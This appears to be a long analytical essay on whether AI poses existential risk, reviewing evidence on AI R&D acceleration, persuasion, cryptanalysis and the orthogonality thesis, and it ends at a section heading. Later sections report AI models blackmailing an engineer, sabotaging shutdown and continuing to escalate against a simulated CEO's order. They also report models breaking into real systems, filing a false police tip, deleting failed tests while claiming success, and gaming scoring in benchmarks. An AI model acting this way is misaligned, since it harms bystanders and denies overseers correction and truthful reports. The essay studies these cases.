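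METR used internal data from Anthropic to examine how much AI is speeding up AI development there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

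Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of the research AI performs, and having independent evaluators inside the company verify them.

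The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been late to benefit from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. On this account each company has sped up once, whereas research done by AI should make progress speed up repeatedly as the models improve. Another year of data could help distinguish between the two explanations.

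Even if METR is right, a large speed-up would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued progress is enough for step 2, even without acceleration.

### A proof that learning is too hard

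Some critics think theory rules out what the trends suggest. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that machines can't learn to do it from data in any practical amount of time.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. From these she must produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might at least slightly more often than chance. The paper proves that a fast method for this would also solve a problem already known to be hard, which is to distinguish data that some small program predicts perfectly from data that no small program predicts better than chance. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method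 can do that in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. The paper concludes that existing AI systems are at best "decoys".

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof assumes, without justification, that human behaviour could follow any pattern, including patterns designed to be impossible to learn. Real behaviour has structure, and real learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit it. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar result, that training even a three-unit network is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in the large class called NP. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because the cases they meet in practice are not the worst ones.

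The success of language models supports Guerzhoy. They predict what people write far better than chance, so human writing can't be as hard to learn as the data in the proof. No single system could refute the theorem, since it concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't refute it either, because a method can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be practical. But the theorem is about imitating people, whereas step 2 is about outperforming them, which a machine can do without behaving like a person, for example by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

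### What would count against step 2

Another task that AI can't do would be weak evidence against step 2, because AI learned to do many earlier examples within a year or two. A plateau in one measure would also be weak evidence, as the flat years of pretraining loss showed. Slower progress would not be enough either, because step 2 has no deadline.

A stronger result would be a lasting failure at open-ended work. Suppose companies trained several more generations of models specifically to choose research questions, design studies and judge arguments, and experts rated the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. If ratings of the models' work leveled off well below those of good human researchers while scores on checkable tasks kept climbing, that would suggest that the recent gains depend on having known answers to check against, and that present methods may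 not produce machines that surpass people in nearly all cognitive work.

METR's test-design task could become part of such a study, but the number of attempts matters. A model with a 10% chance of producing a useful design on each attempt would have about a 12% chance of producing none in 20 attempts. In 100 attempts, it would almost certainly produce at least one.

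## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

Step 3 of the argument claims that greater intelligence brings greater power over events. The argument needs this step because an AI system that proves the Riemann hypothesis does not gain control over anything by doing so. Short versions of the argument tend to leave the step out. When Harris compares people to ants, for example, he assumes that superintelligent machines would be powerful.

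### Gorillas, beetles and colonies

Defenders usually support step 3 by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. If people owe this power to their intelligence, a more intelligent machine could put people in the gorillas' position. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. Carlsmith often uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the danger, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

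*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists three objections. One is that humans may dominate because of their culture rather than their individual intelligence. People store what they learn in books and tools, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years while human power has grown enormously, which supports the objection. But companies train language models on a large share of what people have written, so AI starts with a culture too, and identical copies can pool what they learn. AI does not inherit the physical part of human culture, such as the steelworks it would need to use what it has learned about making steel.

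Another objection is that more intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that they have dominated beetles. The two rarely compete, and elephants can't invent pesticides. Perhaps intelligence brings dominance only once a species can invent tools and pass them on. Humans would then be the only example, and one case can't show how much more power further intelligence would bring. It may also matter that humans have already passed that threshold. Unlike gorillas, which never understood what kind of rival they had, people can study AI, pass laws about it and use other AI systems against it.

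"Cognitive ability" is also a broad term. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but doesn't dominate anyone. The AI researcher Richard Ngo avoids this problem by referring only to the kinds of task people use to maintain and exert control. His version is an improvement, but it leaves open which tasks those are and whether AI does them better than people.

The remaining objection is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. This is a reason to doubt that people would die, but it hardly counts against step 3, since empires had power over their colonies. Independence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because empires depended on the labour of the people they ruled, who could learn to use the same weapons and methods of government. A machine might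 not need human labour, and people can't learn to think at the speed of a computer.

### What thinking does not supply

Power over people is the ability to get what one wants even when they want something else. Intelligence helps with choosing what to do, but a choice has no effect by itself. An engineer who has designed a perfect bridge still needs to test the soil, buy the steel, raise the money, get permission and hire workers. The table applies this distinction between choosing an action and carrying it out to an AI.

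| What an AI would need | Why thinking alone doesn't supply it | How intelligence might help to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Some facts come only from observation or experiment | Choosing better experiments, learning more from old data |
| Materials and machines | Other people own them | Buying them, or breaking into the computers that run them |
| Money | A program starts with none | Trading, selling work, fraud |
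| Legal authority | The law gives it to people and organizations | Acting through a person or a company |
| Cooperation | People can refuse | Persuasion, payment, deception |

Some of these can be used to get others. Money buys materials, and a cooperative person can sign contracts. An AI might therefore need only one of these to start with.

An AI could get people to cooperate without tricking them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person. It would then gain influence with everyone's consent, but its partners would gain too, and if several AI systems made offers, people could choose among them.

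People might also hand over authority without being asked. Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child king, who holds power officially but can't use it well because his advisers are so much more competent. They also give the objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. For instance, a route planner finds the way better than most drivers, but the driver chooses the destination and can tell whether she has arrived. The king analogy fits better when people can no longer judge whether the advice was good.

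Extra intelligence may also help less with some problems than with others. Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) quotes the writer Richard Hanania, who thinks that someone with an IQ of 120 would have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China. He isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything, because the problem is too hard. The same goes for predicting the world's GDP in 2250. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could plan the distant future in detail. It matters less in contests, where an AI could choose problems that more thought does help to solve. A trader, for example, can get rich by being right slightly more often than other traders, without being able to predict the distant future.

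### Waiting for experiments

A short formula makes Pinker's point about slow experiments exact. Suppose that a project spends a share w of its time waiting for physical experiments and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the whole project becomes

1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. In the earlier example of a discovery that is one-tenth waiting, w = 0.1. Even infinitely fast thought would make a ten-year project of that kind only ten times faster, because the year of waiting would remain.

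| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Harris's machine thinks a million times faster than a person. If 10% of the time a person would spend on a project is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, the machine would finish less than 1% sooner than one that thinks a thousand times faster. In the week that Harris describes, it would get through about ten weeks' worth of the project instead of 20,000 years' worth.

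Better planning could reduce the waiting by cutting the number of experiments, and a well-funded project could reduce it by running many at once. If the machine in the example needed half as many experiments, it would finish in six months and be 20 times faster. Other delays are harder to shorten, such as the wait for a trial to show whether a drug still works after five years.

The limit also allows a large advantage. Someone who does in one year what takes a rival ten has a nine-year lead, which could decide a war. Like mathematics, most attacks on computers involve almost no waiting.

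### Breaking codes and finding flaws

Cryptography is therefore a good place to look for cases where intelligence brings power. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, and the US government's standards institute was considering it as a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

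HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry of the grid could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until the model found one. For the smallest keys, the expected work needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would have required doubling their size, which removed much of the scheme's appeal.

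This reasoning was impressive but had little effect on events. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that the designers withdrew the scheme, and considers this encouraging because the review process worked. No working system had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The effect was also small because Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June. Someone who found a practical attack on a widely used scheme and kept it secret could forge signatures at will, which would give them real power over other people without a factory or laboratory.

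The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the method in a week, and two people then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anyone who needs other people to trust a discovery has to wait for such checks, but a thief can find out whether a stolen key works by trying it.

Exploiting software flaws is closer to everyday crime. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Yet attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck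 traced to AI tools.

If the number of flaws doubles while the share attacked stays at 1.4%, the number attacked also doubles. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026).

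Attackers have therefore gained something from the surge, but much less than one would expect from the number of discoveries. Besides a flaw, they need a target that runs the faulty software, a way to reach it and something to gain. But a single flaw can be enough to break into a bank or a power company, so the share of flaws that nobody uses is poor evidence about what the most capable attacker could do.

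### More productive workers, unchanged profits

Companies already have money, legal authority and staff, so if intelligence was what they lacked, AI should have large effects there. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though more organizations were using it on a large scale.

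About 6% of respondents were in organizations that McKinsey calls high performers, where AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has a "significant" effect. These organizations had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations are slow to make use of inventions.

However, profit is an imperfect measure of AI's effect. If every company in an industry becomes more productive, competition may force them to lower prices, and customers get the benefit. The survey also measures what people have achieved with AI as a tool. An AI that ran its own company would not have to wait for managers to change their habits, though it would still need customers and suppliers.

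### Winning arguments and getting a hearing

Researchers have more directly tested AI's ability to win cooperation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions.

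Much of AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

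AI can change behaviour too. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

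All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own purposes. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about the policy shifted another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote, the open conversation would have moved about 21% of people, and the eight weeks about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

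The chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. Even those who did see it changed their views only a little, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The group also found the chatbot more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained. A more forceful one might have persuaded more people, but more people would have noticed the attempt.

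Political campaigns have also struggled to get people to engage with chatbots. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign targeted in the 2026 midterm elections replied to its chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

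An AI that was willing to lie might do better. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Ethics rules limit most experiments to persuasion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum. The accounts posed as real people, including a trauma counsellor, and changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so they were already willing to listen. Weighing all the evidence, Linch puts AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

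Elections may be the wrong comparison for loss of control. A campaign has to get the attention of millions of people who are mostly uninterested. An AI trying to get help from an engineer who works with it all day would already have her attention, and it might need to persuade only her. None of these experiments tested that situation.

### Tasks that would test step 3

In most of these cases, people supplied the AI with its money, access or audience, so the results don't show what intelligence can achieve alone. A better test would give an AI and a team of skilled people the same modest resources and compare the results. For example, each could start a business on the same small budget, without using its backers' names. If the AI ended the year with many times as much money as the team, and did so again in other markets, it would have turned its cognitive advantage into economic power.

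Similar contests could cover the other needs. In a laboratory, an AI would have to reach the same result as experts with a tenth of the experiments, which would raise the limits in the table above. In computer security, it would have to break into a test network while defenders used AI that was almost as good. In negotiation, it would have to get better terms from strangers who knew what it was, had advisers of their own and could walk away. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Trying to get people to sign a bad contract would test that prediction, unlike asking them to give a few pence to charity.

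Winning from an equal start would not show that an AI could overcome people who begin with nearly all the money, machines and legal authority. Researchers could handicap the AI by giving the human team ten times its budget, then a hundred times. The handicap at which the AI stopped winning would measure how much of an advantage its intelligence gave it. If models' reasoning improved greatly from one generation to the next but that handicap barely grew, step 3 would be in serious doubt.

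## Whether AI systems pursue aims against ours, and whether people can correct them

An AI that won such contests would threaten people only if it used its advantage against them and they couldn't stop it, which step 4 claims may happen. When Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis in 2012, hardly any AI systems existed to test it on, so people mostly argued about step 4 using logic. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments, and in 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems during tests.

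### One word, two meanings

Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it roughly like this:

- Premise 1: AI may well become superintelligent, and people could not control it if it did.
- Premise 2: An agent can combine any degree of intelligence with any goals.
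- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI might therefore cause an existential catastrophe.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if each has its own sense of the word. Premise 1 needs general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. Premise 2 needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends without questioning the ends. With the senses marked, the premises become:

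- Premise 1*: AI may well reach superhuman *general* intelligence, and people could not control it if it did.
- Premise 2*: An agent can combine any degree of *instrumental* intelligence with any goals.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the same way, "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that part of a river lends money. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the other parts might still affect a system's goals.

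The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so Müller and Cannon test each meaning. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks false. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, and a more intelligent being should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is in doubt. Programs already play Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, which requires thinking about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare the ordinary program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. The dangerous one is more like a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may decide to lose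 a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the argument expect it to have thoughts such as "I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose", but not "Some things are more important than winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can work out that banks and off switches are relevant to winning would never work out that its goal needs examining.

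### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Thinking about banks and off switches serves the goal of winning at Go, so it is still instrumental. A superintelligence could also think about ethics, since it could think about anything that people can, but it might not agree with us. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if a Go program takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", good reasoning would lead it to reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, because the claim is false under that definition.

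Häggström also explains why a machine might examine its goal and keep it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each, so it will usually keep its goal, as Omohundro's chess robot would. But it would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did.

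Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal. The reasoning would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. If each claim had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were true, which would reduce the risk by only an eighth.

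A machine that acted on the moral truth might still endanger people. If that truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

### What survives of the objection

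Häggström is more convincing on whether the argument is valid. It can use a single sense of "intelligence" throughout: the ability to find effective means to one's ends in almost any surroundings. A machine with that ability would have to understand ethics, if only to predict what people will do. But Müller and Cannon's objection works only if this understanding would change the machine's goals, and it need not, just as a historian can understand a religion thoroughly without converting to it.

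Their objection still exposes a weakness in the argument, because premise 2 is only about what is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. Häggström replies that a risk only requires a probability above zero. That saves the conclusion but makes it weak, since the size of the risk depends on which goals training produces.

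The paperclip machine is also a poor model of current AI. The machine has one explicit goal and uses it to evaluate every proposed change. Training gives a language model many tendencies, some of which conflict, and no engineer has written down a standard for choosing among them. Such a system might revise its aims much as people do, and the new aims could be better or worse than the old ones.

Language models learn from human writing, so they have access to ethical thoughts, and these sometimes affect what they do. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude found that a new AI model had apparently failed a safety test. A simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected Claude's warning. Claude kept raising the alarm after the simulated Amodei told it to stop, and it helped an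 employee blow the whistle.

Many people would approve, but the man in charge couldn't correct the machine. If Müller and Cannon are right that a more intelligent AI would reflect on its goals, its aims might improve, but it might also become less willing to take orders. That would be dangerous if its moral judgment were ever wrong.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Two sets of experiments in 2025 seemed to show AI models protecting themselves. In the first, which Fortune (2025) describes, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to email. The emails showed that another AI system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

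The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct by AI models in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Models from companies other than Anthropic behaved similarly, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* notes that models often did so despite direct commands not to. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use.

The second set came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. It instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

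Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it. When the two researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. One would expect this from a system trying to work out which order matters more, and it is hard to explain as a wish to survive. But Palisade later tested newer models and found that several sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions and reached 97% in the worst case.

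Another problem with the blackmail test is that it resembles a thriller. Researchers put the threat and the engineer's affair in front of the model, and novels that mention such a secret usually make use of it. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this criticism. In Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The model may have been continuing a familiar story, but it could still harm a real engineer if it did the same with real email.

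Anthropic also asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved less when it classified the situation as a test than when it classified it as real. This counts against the idea that it blackmailed people only because it recognized that the scenario was fictional, although a model's classification of its situation can be unreliable. The whistleblowing experiment faces similar criticism, but its lead researcher thinks such findings still reveal serious gaps in control and accountability, according to the Bureau.

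### Real websites and real victims

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as fiction because they happened on real systems. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on access to data, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

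Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

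Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The police's system marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

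The model had a task and a form it could use, and its instructions didn't cover the situation. A careful person would have stopped anyway, so the model either didn't recognize that a false tip could hurt someone or gave that risk too little weight. Nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead the police.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in detail in September, and the models had behaved quite differently in each.

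Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. An unnamed research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and later realized its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

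Claude Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers strengthened that evidence, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

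In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the developer's usual protections against hacking were off.

Agents' behavior looks milder in ordinary use than in security exercises, which are unusual in asking models to break into things. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them and of agents evading checks in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

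A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user complaints, 121 of which a language model rated as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show how common misbehaviour is.

### Obstacles and lasting aims

Anthropic found no evidence in the four break-ins that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. That distinguishes these incidents from the conflict that step 4 describes. A courier who runs red lights to deliver parcels on time breaks the law, as does one who steals the parcels. If the employer stops fining drivers for late deliveries, the first courier no longer has a reason to run red lights, but the thief will keep stealing because he is using the job to pursue an aim of his own.

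Most of the recorded misbehaviour resembles the first courier's. The model meets an obstacle to its task and gets around it without giving enough weight to the rules or to other people. It no longer has a reason to misbehave once the task ends. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes a commentator named Gan, who says that nobody should be surprised when an AI given only a goal and a free choice of methods does things outside the intended scope.

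Defenders of the argument reply that an AI might kill people without hostility, because they obstruct its task. The chess robot has no grudge against the owner who gets in its way, and the owner's safety depends on how much weight the robot gives to people. The difference between removing an obstacle and pursuing a lasting aim also shrinks as tasks get longer, as with a machine that runs a business for years.

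Learning to cheat may also lead a model to behave in worse ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, while training on real programming tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Perhaps a model that is rewarded for breaking some rules learns to get around rules in general. Because the model was experimental, the study shows that cheating can lead to such behavior but not how often it does.

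A follow-up by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 describes models that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. The cases include an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to a program. Anthropic presents them as concrete examples of dangers that had been abstract. Like the blackmail tests, they show what models can do, but they don't measure how often models do it in ordinary work.

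### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The best comparison between developers comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

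| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

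The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. If greater ability made cheating unavoidable, the most capable models should have the highest rates. Cheating rates also differ almost eightfold among Google's models. Something developers do in training or design therefore makes a large difference, which is good evidence that people can reduce this kind of fault.

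However, very different faults can produce the same average. A model that cheats 4% of the time might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or it might cheat in about one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first fault would probably be easier to fix, because engineers would know where to look.

A low rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions in simulated security exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on different tasks, so the low rate there doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the worry that small cheats predict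 serious ones. The September result suggests that the absence of small cheats may not be reassuring either.

### Whether people can correct the faults

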